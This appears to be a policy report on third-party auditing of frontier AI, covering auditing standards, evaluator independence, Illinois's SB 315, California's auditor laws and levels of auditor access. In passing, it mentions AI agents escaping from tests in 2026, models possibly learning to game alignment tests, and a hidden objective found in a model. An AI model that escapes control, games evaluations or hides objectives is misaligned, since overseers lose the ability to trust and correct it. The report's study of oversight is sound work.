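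Some of this variety is justified, because a surgical robot and a hiring tool can fail in different ways. The confusion over who counts as an auditor is harder to justify, since it has little to do with the type of system. The review excluded ISO standards and ended its search in late 2024, and about a third of its documents concerned healthcare, so its figures describe researchers' proposals better than the work of commercial auditors today.

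### Standards for managing AI

Under ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard published in December 2023, a company writes a policy, assesses risks, selects controls, checks its own work and corrects faults. A certification body can then audit these arrangements. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets requirements for the certification bodies, including their auditors' competence in AI. The two standards come close to the system in financial auditing, which has separate rules for companies and auditors.

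Certification doesn't settle how to score a test. A company could count a test as passed if one attempt in ten succeeds, or score it by the average attempt, and be certified either way as long as it wrote down its rule and followed it. The certificate would still be useful if it showed that the company keeps good records, because another auditor could use them to recalculate the score.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has proposed a first draft of a broader standard on testing AI. The draft would help organisations choose tests to suit a system and a purpose. NIST does not expect it to prescribe particular methods, because methods are changing too quickly. NIST intends to hand the draft to standards bodies, and would then have no more say than an ordinary contributor.

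*Making It Possible for the Auditing of AI* (Li and Goel, 2024) starts from the records an auditor needs. It reviews academic and regulatory work and groups the measures that make a system auditable according to the process under examination and the party responsible for it. A list of these records could have helped New York's bias auditors, who struggled to get data, but it does not settle how much evidence is enough.

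The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that links certification to insurance, published a standard for AI agents called AIUC-1 in 2025. It combines a review of a company's controls with tests of its agent. Its backers compare it to SOC 2, a report on a company's data controls that accountants issue under the rules of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. Insurance gives the certifier a reason to be strict, because lenient testing can lead to claims. That incentive works best for common losses that an insurer can price, such as an agent giving customers wrong refunds, and is weaker for a catastrophe that no insurer could pay for.

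### Levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues want each audit to state how much confidence it supports. A reader could then distinguish a brief check of one system from a deeper investigation, even if both reached the same favourable conclusion. The lowest of their four AI Assurance Levels reflects current best practice, and they recommend it as a baseline for advanced AI generally. They propose the second level as a near-term goal for the leading companies. At that level, auditors see more unpublished information, rely less on the company's statements and assess risks across the whole company.

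The levels describe how deeply the auditor looks, but do not set the number of attempts or the pass mark. Brundage and colleagues favour a standardised process but want auditors to choose specific methods and define their own metrics, so that they don't merely confirm tests the company selected. This protects the auditor from the company's influence, but two second-level audits of the same model could produce results of 12% and 72%.

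The proposal is clearer about how long a finding should last. Auditors would state the assumptions behind each conclusion, and the conclusion would lapse if any of them stopped being true. If an auditor cleared a chatbot on the assumption that a filter blocked certain requests, removing the filter would end the clearance. Automated monitoring would cover the parts that change quickly, while auditors would return periodically to review those that change more slowly, such as governance. Developers adjust their products constantly, so someone would have to decide which changes are important enough to end a conclusion.

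Brundage and colleagues recommend that policymakers create a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB. It would set standards, subject to government approval, and could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Such a body could set the missing numbers, or at least punish an auditor who picked a scoring rule to please a client.

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, groups outside assessments by whether they confirm a company's claim, add an independent method or supply expertise the company lacks. The purpose affects how closely the assessor's procedure should match the company's. An assessor confirming a claim should repeat the company's test with the same number of attempts. One hired to add an independent method should probably do something different, and a different score may then be useful information rather than a mistake. The association's report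 describes what its members do "where appropriate", which leaves companies to decide when they need an assessor.

### AEF-1 and its critic

The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of twelve research organisations, tried to standardise the terms on which evaluators work. Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI systems, founded and chairs the network, according to Transluce's *Governance*. On 4 December 2025 the network published AEF-1, a standard and checklist of minimum conditions for independent evaluations. It bars a company from controlling its evaluator and requires the evaluator to disclose potential conflicts of interest, among other conditions. Transluce, METR and the biosecurity group SecureBio were early adopters.

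AEF-1 could stop an evaluator from hiding an unfavourable connection, but making evaluators independent isn't enough to establish how they should score a test. Two evaluators who met every condition could still disagree about the 12% model.

In late 2026 the researcher Joe Bak-Coleman questioned whether the network's members were independent. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) traces money from billionaires who invest in AI companies to charities that fund evaluators, and follows staff who move between the companies, charities and evaluators. For example, the head of Guidelight, an AI standards group, previously worked for OpenAI and a charity linked to effective altruism, a movement that funds much work on AI risk.

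Bak-Coleman applies a test from METR's own policy, which is whether a reasonable outsider who knew of a conflict would trust the assessment materially less. The post compares the arrangement to an oil company's investors funding the groups that check it. Bak-Coleman blames the structure rather than individual bad faith, and does not identify a result that these ties changed. The argument is therefore strongest as a reason for the public to doubt the evaluators, which matters if lawmakers want people to rely on their reports. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, found similar questions about the field's independence and the state of its science as Anthropic and OpenAI expanded their work with outsiders.

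People involved in the project responded by pointing Bak-Coleman to AEF-1. A second post, Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that AEF-1 has large gaps:

- **Past and future jobs.** The checklist asks whether staff "simultaneously work" for the company under evaluation or a direct competitor. It doesn't ask about a job they have just left, past consulting or a pending offer. The scientific journal PNAS, by contrast, treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.
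- **Competitors.** AEF-1 bars control by the company under evaluation but not expressly by its rivals, although evaluators must disclose a rival's shareholding. Goodfire, which OpenAI appointed as an assessor in November 2026, had received an investment from Anthropic in 2025. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.
- **Relatives and donors.** In an invented example, a man gives his sister his shares in an AI company and then evaluates it with money from a charity run by their father, who invested in the company. No specific question on the checklist would reveal this.
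- **Future access.** An evaluator who wants the company's next contract has a reason to be gentle, even with no financial tie today.

In the most awkward example, one of METR's evaluators was discussing a job with Anthropic during the assessment that included METR's review of the August risk report, yet the checklist recorded "No" for simultaneous employment. That answer was accurate, which supports Bak-Coleman's complaint about the question. But METR had disclosed the talks itself, which is how Bak-Coleman learned of them. AEF-1 also has a general duty to disclose relevant conflicts, which may cover those its specific questions miss. METR's report wasn't wholly favourable, since it disagreed with Anthropic about the warning threshold, but nobody can know whether the job talks softened it.

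The network could close the gap in its employment disclosures by making one question cover several years. Evaluators' wish to be invited back is harder to address, because disclosing it doesn't remove it. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a central body to accredit and fund evaluators, which could make them less dependent on the companies they examine. Bak-Coleman's questions would then apply to the clearinghouse's donors and staff.

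### Fixed standards or a standing board

Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* that writing fixed auditing standards for AI is "actively harmful". They expect competing standards to multiply, go out of date and be ignored. Within about a year, for example, ChatGPT received new underlying models, image generation and new ways for other software to use it, so a standard written for its first version would soon have been inadequate.

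The danger a model poses can also change while the model stays the same. In 2023 a program called AutoGPT combined several copies of a language model to carry out multi-step plans. Manheim and colleagues point out that earlier audits of the model had not tested for this use. A model that writes code may also become more dangerous when better software for designing biological molecules appears.

Manheim and colleagues propose a permanent board that would keep revising auditing methods, as comparable bodies do in finance, aviation and nuclear power. Auditors would examine the finished model, how the company builds and monitors its systems, and whether its employees take safety seriously. The board would consult developers, governments and people harmed by AI. Manheim and colleagues also warn that industry can capture such bodies.

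A simple calculation supports their worry about fixed rules. Suppose a standard requires ten attempts, and a model succeeds once in every thousand. The auditor has a 1% chance of seeing a success. If attackers can later make a thousand attempts, they have a 63% chance of at least one success. A board could raise the required number as attackers became able to make more attempts, whereas a number written into a statute might not change for years.

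A permanent board can still be slow. The PCAOB took 21 years to replace its interim auditing standards. An AI board would need deadlines for revising its rules, or the power to issue temporary ones. Auditors would still need a current set of rules on the day they sign a report, so the argument against static standards is partly about who writes them.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving a personal view, thinks the discussion of auditing is ahead of the science. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there is no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and that companies' claims about this risk are too vague to prove or disprove. Good scores on alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend, may only show that it learned to do well on them.

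Cotra wants outside investigators to develop hypotheses, produce much more evidence and publish enough of it for other scientists to reach their own conclusions. Rival companies could then copy what works, and outsiders could tell rigorous evaluators from lenient ones. METR tried to follow this approach when it investigated an incident involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face. It published its methodology but not its prompts or code. Readers could check much of the reasoning but couldn't repeat the whole analysis, so the investigation fell short of the reproducibility that the government network wants.

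Cotra's objection is convincing when an auditor has to judge whether a company might lose control of its AI. It is much weaker when the auditor checks whether the company ran the five tests it promised or kept records of every attempt. Auditors can do those checks now, and the results would help produce the evidence Cotra wants.

Others want common standards before the science is settled. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* reports that experts at a workshop organised by Stanford, MIT and Princeton called for standardised evaluation practices, clearer terms and legal protection for outside evaluators. In September 2026 more than a hundred people, including Bogen, Brundage and the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, a letter about evaluators who work inside AI companies.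 It asks for conditions on independence, access and publication to be "increasingly standardized, codified, and enforced".

The two sides disagree less than their language suggests. The letter mainly calls for fixed rules on who evaluates and on what terms, while Manheim and colleagues mainly object to fixed methods. A legislature could set rules on conflicts of interest, record-keeping and reporting now, and let a board revise the tests.

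A reporting rule would help a great deal with disagreements over the number of attempts, but it would not settle them. If every auditor published the result of each attempt at each task, readers could see whether a 12% average came from a few easy tasks or from luck on all of them, and could calculate the score under another rule. For dangerous tasks, an auditor could publish the results without the prompts. A regulator enforcing a 50% limit would still need the law, or a board acting under it, to specify which score counts.

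## Illinois requires audits and California registers auditors, 2026

In July 2026, Illinois made audits compulsory for the largest AI developers, although there was no agreed procedure for conducting them. Two months later, California adopted laws to register auditors and develop standards for their work, but did not require any company to hire an auditor.

Senator Mary Edly-Allen filed the text of the Illinois bill, SB 315, on 11 May. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) records that the Senate passed it 52 to 5 on 21 May and the House 110 to 0 on 27 May. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Trump administration strongly opposed any state law regulating AI developers.

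The Illinois General Assembly's final law, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, has the same audit provisions as the engrossed bill that the Senate sent to the House, because the House made no amendments. The act also keeps a drafting error from that bill. Its exemption of whistleblowers' reports from public records requests cites Section 30, but the whistleblower rules are in Section 20.

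### Who must hire an auditor, and whom

The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. In its first year, developers must report serious incidents within 72 hours and publish a report with each new model, and the largest must register with the state. The duties to publish a frontier AI framework and to hire an auditor begin on 1 January 2028.

Only large frontier developers need an auditor. The definition is the same as in California's SB 53 and depends on revenue as well as computing power, so a laboratory that spends billions on training but earns little is exempt, however capable its models are. The audit duty starts 90 days after a developer first qualifies. A developer whose revenue first passes $500 million in 2028 would qualify on 1 January 2029, and its audit duty would start on 1 April.

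The auditor checks compliance with Section 10 of the act, which covers the framework, the reports on new models, the summaries of risks from internal use and the ban on misleading statements. The duty to report incidents to the state and the protections for whistleblowers are in other sections, so an auditor could clear a company without examining either, unless the company's own framework deals with them.

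Auditors need "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. A large accounting firm could qualify if it had brought in such experts before. The developer chooses the auditor, and no public body has to approve the choice.

In Illinois, the auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer may not make the auditor's payment, or its amount, depend on the findings. The act doesn't define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether a separate consulting contract would count. It also doesn't limit how many years a developer may use the same audit firm, or restrict jobs before or after the audit. The EU's Digital Services Act is stricter about related services and how long a firm may stay. The Illinois act does require the auditor to disclose the conflicts of interest of everyone who worked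 on the audit, so readers may learn of a tie that the law permits.

### What the auditor sees and reports

The developer must give the auditor "all materials reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of everything it has published under the act. The clause does not mention interviewing staff or running a model, whereas the Digital Services Act expressly covers staff and test environments. An auditor in Illinois who wants to repeat a test may therefore have to argue that the model itself is a necessary "material".

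The developer may make the auditor work on its premises, sign a confidentiality agreement, limit note-taking, and not copy, keep or remove documents, if this protects trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Such limits are reasonable for model weights or a list of prompts that defeat a safeguard, but harder to justify for minutes of the meeting that approved a release. They also conflict with the documentation rule in financial auditing. An auditor who leaves without notes may be unable to show later what the opinion was based on.

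The auditor's report must describe whether the developer has "substantially complied" with Section 10. It must describe any "material deviations", explain them and recommend improvements. It must include a detailed assessment of the company's internal controls, including whether senior staff have the authority to carry them out. The report also names the people who did the audit, describes their methods and the information they reviewed, and carries the lead auditor's signature. It does not have to state whether the assurance is reasonable or limited.

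Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a redacted version on its website with a high-level summary of the findings. It must also send the redacted report to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. The act sets no deadline for the auditor to finish, so the first reports may appear well after January 2028. A company that misdescribes unfavorable findings in its summary could violate the ban on misleading statements about its compliance with its framework.

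### Whether the state sees the full report

The act does not entitle the state to an unredacted report. If the agency or the attorney general asks for access, the developer must give them the report "with redactions". As in the public version, the developer can redact to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws.

An earlier version of the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), filed on 11 May, let the developer withhold from officials only what federal law required it to withhold. The second amendment, of 19 May, replaced that rule with the wider list of reasons for withholding material. It also exempted "any unredacted version" of an audit report in the state's possession from public records requests. The drafters therefore expected that officials might sometimes hold a full report,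 even though they had removed the provision that would have given officials one.

The state could still get a full report if the developer volunteered it, or if the attorney general sued and a court ordered the developer to produce it. The developer must keep an unredacted copy while the model is in use and for five years afterwards. But the attorney general would have to suspect a violation before suing, and the developer may have redacted the passages most likely to raise suspicion. The act gives the auditor no separate way to report to officials.

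The company must describe and justify each redaction as far as it can without revealing the redacted information. No outsider reviews the redactions before publication. An auditor could review them the following year, because the redaction rule is part of Section 10. New York's pending bills would expressly require this check and give the state the full report.

Illinois officials do not have to read even the redacted version. The act requires the agency and the attorney general to review developers' incident reports, but it does not assign anyone to follow up on an auditor's findings.

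### Penalties, registration and federal substitutes

Only the attorney general can sue a large developer under the act for failing to have the audit done, failing to publish a required document, or breaking its own framework. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A bad report does not trigger an automatic penalty or a deadline for fixing problems, but any deviation from the framework that the auditor describes is evidence of a violation. The act does not penalize auditors for careless work.

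A clean audit report gives a company no immunity and no presumption of compliance, but it would still have some legal value. The ban on misleading statements does not cover statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, and a company could cite its auditor's opinion as grounds for believing that it had followed its framework.

The registration duty eases the problem of "null compliance" that employers' silence caused in New York City. From 2027, a large frontier developer must file a yearly statement and pay a share of the cost of administering the law to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in Illinois. The agency must publish a list of the companies that have filed, so anyone can see which companies accept that the law applies to them and look for their audits. A company that fails to file when required faces a penalty of $1,000 a day.

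The act also lets a developer comply by following a federal rule that the state agency has designated. The rule's requirements for reporting serious incidents must be at least substantially equivalent to the state's, and the rule must require independent audits of the developer's risk assessments and incident reporting. In the 11 May version, a federal rule without any audit could have qualified. A developer that chooses this route and then breaks the federal rule violates the Illinois act. This option differs from federal preemption, which would displace the state's law whether or not Illinois agreed.

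### An auditing standard that the act does not name

Auditors must work "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". The act doesn't name any such standards or practices, or assign an agency to choose or write them. The American accounting rules called "generally accepted auditing standards" don't specify how many attempts a red team should make or how many of a company's tests an auditor should recheck.

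One auditor could follow ISAE 3000, as the big accounting firms did under the Digital Services Act, or combine it with AEF-1. Another might use its own methods and call them best practice. Readers could compare the methods, since the report must describe them, but would have no basis in the law for saying that one was wrong.

The vagueness makes poor audits hard to punish. Suppose an auditor spends three days reading policies and interviews nobody. To prove that the company didn't obtain the required audit, the attorney general would have to persuade a court that a generally accepted standard for AI existed and that three days of reading fell short of it. The company would call its own expert to dispute both points.

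### A strict framework and a lax one

Another problem is that the auditor does not have to decide whether a developer's standards are any good, or whether the model is safe. The law firm Akerman and the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights both describe the audit as a check on whether developers follow their own standards.

Two hypothetical companies, Aster and Birch, each release eight models in a year. In its framework, Aster promises to run five named tests on every model, including one in which outside specialists check whether the model can help someone make a biological weapon. Birch promises in its framework to assess biological risk "where appropriate". Aster skips the outside test once, on a minor update, because the specialists are busy. Birch tests one model and writes a memo for each of the other seven explaining why no test was needed.

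| | Aster | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Tests the framework promised | 40 | No fixed number |
| Tests the company ran | 39 | 1 |
| What the auditor reports | One deviation | No deviations |
| Largest fine for breaking its framework | $1 million, for a first violation | None |

Birch gets the better report even though Aster did far more testing. Aster could run fewer tests next year and still get a clean report if it rewrites its framework to promise an outside test only for major releases. It would have to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

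Aster's result also depends on the auditor. Aster ran 97.5% of the promised tests, so one auditor might decide that it "substantially complied" and that a single missed test on a minor update was not a material deviation. Another might treat any missed biological weapons test as a material deviation. The 11 May version would have prevented this disagreement by requiring auditors to report every instance of noncompliance they identified.

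Some parts of the act limit Birch's advantage. Both frameworks are public, so a customer or journalist can see how little Birch promised. As under SB 53, a company must summarise its risk assessments for each new model, and its framework must cover ten topics, though a vague paragraph can be enough to cover one. New York's pending bills would require an auditor to point out where a framework was too unclear to check, so Birch would get a worse report than Aster in at least that respect.

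The narrow criteria are easier to audit while no auditing standard exists. An auditor can use Aster's records to check whether it ran 40 tests, even with no settled method for judging whether a model is safe. Illinois requires less than SB 1047 did with its test of "reasonable care", and auditors can already do most of what Illinois requires. The main exception is the assessment of internal controls, which requires judging whether a company's procedures work.

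### The objections

At a committee hearing on 13 May, the Senate Republican leader, John Curran, complained that the bill would let his "next-door neighbor" act as the auditor. He was right about that version, which required only that the audit be independent and follow "best practices". A week later, after Edly-Allen filed amendments, Ninia Linero of the trade group TechNet still objected that private parties would make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certification. The news publisher CNHI reported both remarks.

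NetChoice, the trade association that challenged California's children's privacy law, made the longest case against the audit. Bos (2026), in *Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, told a House committee on 26 May that AI safety auditors had no recognised certification, licensing or oversight, and that the bill created no way to develop them. Bos argued that companies would have to hire "non-existent auditors" or risk fines of up to $3 million. A week later, Bos asked the governor to veto the whole bill, or at least strike out the audit clause.

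Bos is right that the act names no standard and creates no body to write one. But auditors assess compliance with Section 10, so the claim that the act contains no standards for what audits should assess is wrong. The claim that companies cannot comply is too strong, since an auditor can check most of Aster's promises with ordinary methods. The House testimony also included objections to a ban on releasing models with "unreasonable" catastrophic risk and to a definition of child safety risk. Neither provision was in the bill the Senate had passed five days earlier, and the veto request omitted both objections.

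Bos predicted that developers would leave for states with clearer rules. Moving offices would not help them much, because the registration duty applies to any large developer that deploys a frontier model in Illinois. Jeremy Kudon, who runs a coalition of AI start-ups called the American Innovators Network, told legislators that audits would be an "expensive requirement" for firms with few lawyers. The $500 million revenue threshold exempts those firms from the audit, though Kudon expects that sum to seem small as AI companies grow. Start-ups that modify a very large model might still have to meet the lighter requirements. The bill's second amendment had clarified who was responsible for a modified model, but its fourth amendment deleted that wording on the day of the Senate vote.

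The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), another trade group, wanted Illinois to study AI audits before requiring them. Its *SB 315- Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (Veto Request)* (2026) asked the state to find out whether credible auditors exist, what standards they would apply and whether the state should license them. It cited Virginia, which is studying whether to license independent organisations to assess AI systems. Connecticut has taken a similar approach.

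The case for a study is stronger than the claim that compliance is impossible, because a year spent choosing an auditing standard would make later audits easier to compare. But a study doesn't give anyone a reason to become an auditor, as Soder and Oueslati's case for a mandate implies. Illinois has in effect allowed almost 18 months between the act's signing and the first audits, which is enough time for a study, but the act doesn't require one.

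### What the amendments changed

According to CNHI, the amendments drew on requests from the state's emergency management agency, the nonprofit Secure AI, Anthropic and Senate Republicans. CNHI does not say who requested which change.

| | Version of 11 May | Enacted version |
|---|---|---|
| First audits | From 2027 | From 2028 |
| How to audit | "Best practices" | "Generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" |
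| Auditor's qualifications | None stated | Demonstrated competence |
| Financial ties | No specific rule | No financial interest on either side; pay can't depend on results |
| Limits on access | None stated | Developer may impose on-site review and restrict notes and copies |
| Faults to report | Any identified noncompliance | Material deviations |
| What officials can see | Everything except what federal law requires the developer to redact | A version with the developer's wider redactions |
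| Publication | Redacted report, with no deadline | Redacted report and summary within 30 days |

The changes to the auditor's qualifications answered Curran's objection by requiring experience of employing or hiring experts in frontier AI safety. The Illinois General Assembly's record of the committee vote on 20 May, *Senate Bill No. 315* (2026), shows that all 13 members, including Curran, supported the second amendment. He later became a co-sponsor. Linero's objection was harder to meet. The amendment added the words "generally accepted auditing standards" but did not create any such standards.

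The bill therefore has better rules on who may audit but weaker ones on what the auditor tells the state. Restrictions on copying are a reasonable way to protect a company's legitimate secrets from an outside firm, but the need for secrecy does not explain why the attorney general, who enforces the law, should see only what the company leaves in the report. The act already exempts full reports held by the state from public records requests, which would have addressed most worries about leaks.

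### The supporters' case

OpenAI and Anthropic, which will have to undergo and pay for the audits, both testified for the bill. OpenAI wanted states to adopt matching laws that would amount to a national standard for the most capable models and exempt smaller companies. Kudon replied that the audit clause undermined this aim, because California and New York had no such clause. The companies' support is some evidence that they think they can comply. It is weaker evidence that the audits will be demanding, since a company that writes its own criteria is unlikely to fail.

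Scott Wisor, policy director of Secure AI, testified that three leading companies had reported in their own evaluations that their models could meaningfully help someone build a biological weapon. If companies themselves report such a danger, the public has reason to want an outsider to check that the promised safeguards exist. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the act as a move from making companies document how they manage risk to making them demonstrate that their processes work as intended. According to Birch, however, an auditor could confirm that a process worked as intended without finding that it reduced any risk.

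Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton Accountable AI Lab, called the bill a positive development but a low baseline. He worries that legislators may treat modest requirements as permanent instead of building on them. Miller (2026), in *Illinois AI oversight law enacted, but questions loom over implementation*, reports that technology lobbyists who oppose the act plan to seek revisions to weaken it before it takes effect.

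### California's verification organisations

On 9 September 2026, Newsom signed SB 813, which deals with how auditors assess AI systems, and AB 1405, which deals with who may work as an auditor. In StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026), he connects the bills to "recent incidents" and calls on the federal government to regulate AI nationally.

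Senator Jerry McNerney wrote SB 813, and the group Fathom sponsored it. The act provides for "independent verification organizations", outside bodies that the state designates as qualified to assess AI models and systems. According to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, California's Government Operations Agency will convene working groups of interested parties to set standards and procedures for these organisations. The coalition is an advocacy group whose members testified for the California bills, but California's approach does differ from that of Illinois, where the law leaves the method to each auditor.

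These organisations could do more than check whether a company keeps its promises. The California Assembly's *SB 813*, a committee analysis written before the final amendments, defined a covered audit as either a check on compliance with state law or an assessment under an "advanced safety standard". If the working groups wrote a demanding standard, an assessor could find that Birch fell short of it even if Birch had followed its own framework.

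SB 813 doesn't require developers to seek an assessment. As CIO Dive notes, companies could already commission independent tests. The law adds designated assessors and common standards. Its usefulness depends on whether customers, insurers or other laws come to require these assessments.

The 2025 version of the bill offered a stronger incentive, because certification of a model could have helped protect its developer in civil lawsuits, according to LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813*. By January 2026, the bill would have created a state AI Standards and Safety Commission, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026). The final act, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), no longer has the commission in its title, and neither StateScoop nor the Transparency Coalition mentions any protection from lawsuits in it.

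Legislators had good reason to leave out the protection, since no one yet knows how strong the assessments will be. Without the protection, though, fewer companies may volunteer. California could reconsider once the working groups have produced standards and outsiders have seen some results.

### California's register of auditors

California's AB 1405 requires the Government Operations Agency to set up a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may offer, sell or carry out a "covered AI audit" without registering. Each auditor pays a yearly fee, gives the agency information to publish, and displays a registration number in advertisements. The public can report misconduct through the agency's website.

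The law bars unregistered people from conducting only "covered" AI audits, although the Transparency Coalition describes the ban as applying to any AI audit. In the 2025 version, a covered audit was one that a state statute required a third party to perform, according to the California Assembly's *AB 1405*. A ban with that scope would do little in a state that requires few such audits. SB 813's definition in the 2026 committee analysis also included voluntary checks on compliance with state law.

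A registered auditor must give the client a report with a signed and dated statement that the audit followed the law. The auditor must refuse work if a financial, business or employment tie could reasonably be expected to impair its independence. It may not seek, negotiate or accept a job with the client while taking part in the audit. The METR evaluator's job talks with Anthropic, which AEF-1's checklist did not capture, would have broken this rule if the assessment had been a covered audit by a registered auditor.

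The final rule also loosened the original limits on auditors working for their clients. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) shows that earlier versions barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit, and from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months. The enacted version replaced these fixed periods with the general test of independence, so an auditor can start work for the client soon after signing the report, as long as neither side discussed the job during the audit. Legislators also delayed the start from 2027 to 2029.

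The agency can investigate violations, remove an auditor from the register and refer the case to the attorney general. Licensed accountants who meet certain conditions are exempt from some of the reporting and independence rules, because the California Board of Accountancy already regulates them. The board would investigate complaints against them and report back to the agency. Illinois has no comparable way to discipline auditors.

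| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 and AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must undergo an audit? | Large frontier developers, every year from 2028 | Nobody |
| Who selects the auditor? | The developer | The client; only registered auditors may do covered audits from 2029 |
| Who sets the methods? | The auditor, under standards the act does not name | Working groups convened by the state |
| Who can discipline an auditor? | No body under the act | The state agency, or the accountancy board for accountants |

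The two states' laws could complement each other. If California's working groups finish in time, an auditor in Illinois could cite their standards as "best practices", and the attorney general could judge a three-day audit against them. However, Illinois's audits start a year before California's register has to open.

### The ASSURE Act, a proposal

On 7 December 2026, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced a California bill that would go much further than either state's law. Her office's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026) describes the bill as strengthening SB 53 with substantive requirements, outside evaluators and enforcement powers. The legislature has not yet voted on it.

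The bill, AB 1, would have the state assign embedded evaluators to large frontier developers. These are outside assessors with lasting access to a company's staff, systems and premises. Developers would lose the choice of auditor that the Illinois and EU laws leave them. An evaluator assigned by the state has less reason to please the company in the hope of being rehired.

Developers would also have to assess their models for catastrophic risk before internal use and before release. Birch could no longer decide for itself that seven of its eight models needed no assessment, though the rule's value would depend on how thorough an assessment had to be. California's Office of Emergency Services could issue emergency orders to contain a serious incident or make a company disclose information about one.

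AB 1 is partly a response to incidents in the summer of 2026 in which AI agents escaped from tests. Bauer-Kahan's office considers it unclear whether any of those incidents met SB 53's threshold for reporting to the state. The bill would make such losses of control reportable and shorten the reporting deadline from 15 days to 24 hours, or from 24 hours to one hour if lives are at imminent risk.

The California bill would bring more companies under the law, Washenko (2026) reports in *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*. The strictest duties would apply to developers that spend over $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development, whatever their revenue, so a laboratory with a huge budget and few sales would no longer be exempt. Mowshowitz (2026) adds in *RTFB* that the bill would lower the computing threshold from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ operations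 and that California's Department of Justice is formally co-sponsoring it. Mowshowitz strongly endorses the bill but expects legislators to fix technical problems in the text, so its terms may change before any vote.

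## Outside evaluators inside AI companies, 2023 to 2026

Outsiders who test an AI system as ordinary users choose their own questions and can publish freely, but they see little of the system and take a legal risk. Testers invited by the company see more, but the company writes the terms. In the autumn of 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began bringing evaluators into their offices, so a voluntary form of the embedded evaluation in Bauer-Kahan's California bill already exists.

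### Testing without permission

A researcher who tries to make a chatbot explain how to build a weapon is usually breaking the company's terms of service, even if the aim is to show that the safeguards fail. The company can close the researcher's account, which may end the study, or sue for breach of contract. If the researcher gets past a technical barrier, computer misuse laws may also apply. A 2020 American ruling held that breaking a site's terms for research is not a crime, but a company can still close an account without going to court.

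People who look for ordinary software flaws have better protection. In October 2024, speakers at the workshop that Stanford HAI helped organise pointed to the legal protections, reporting channels and rewards that exist in software security. Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council said that the law needs to cover research on bias, discrimination and harmful outputs as explicitly as it covers security testing. Nicholas Carlini, then at Google DeepMind, said that a flaw in a model may affect every company that has built a product on it, and that researchers have no settled rule about whom to tell first.

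Academics had already proposed a "safe harbour" for people who test AI in good faith. Companies would promise not to sue researchers who follow agreed rules (the legal part) and not to suspend their accounts (the technical part). The technical part is harder to keep, because a researcher's prompts can look exactly like an attacker's. A company could ask researchers to register first, but it would then be choosing its own critics unless someone independent handled the applications.

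Many speakers at the workshop supported the idea, but it has only partly succeeded. The promise against retaliation in the EU's Code of Practice comes close to the legal part of the idea, but it binds only the companies that signed. California's SB 53 gives outside testers no whistleblower protection.

### What each level of access can show

Researchers call access "black-box" if the auditor can only send queries and read the answers. "White-box" access includes the model's weights and its activations, the numbers it calculates on the way to an answer. "Grey-box" access is in between, and might include the probability the model gave to each word. An auditor may also need records and conversations that are not part of the model.

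| Access | What an auditor can establish | What may stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Queries and answers | That the model does something harmful, and how often in the test | Whether it behaves differently outside a test |
| Word probabilities and raw reasoning text | How close the model came to another answer, and whether it wrote about being tested | Anything the model doesn't write down |
| Weights and activations | Whether internal signs of lying accompany an answer | Which part of training caused the behaviour |
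| Training records, earlier versions and usage logs | Whether training rewarded the behaviour, and whether it happened in real use | Decisions that nobody recorded |
| Staff | Whether the company follows its written procedures, and which records to ask for | Whatever employees are afraid to say |

Querying a model can prove that it has a fault but gives only weak evidence that it has none. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers looked for an objective hidden in a model. A team with the weights and training data found it, but a team that could only send queries did not.

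Companies have good reasons to limit access. Goyal and colleagues note that outsiders can use even ordinary queries to extract training data or train a rival model on the answers. Hackers also target evaluators. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March and probed its systems in May. METR believes they reached no sensitive information, but it called both incidents near-misses and spent more on security afterwards.

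A secure enclave, a sealed-off computing environment, can reduce this risk by running an auditor's test on a model without giving the auditor the model. *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and AVERI, the auditing institute that Brundage directs. Both sides had to approve the test before it could run, and they agreed in advance who would receive the result. According to the pilot's report, the extra computing was under 5%.

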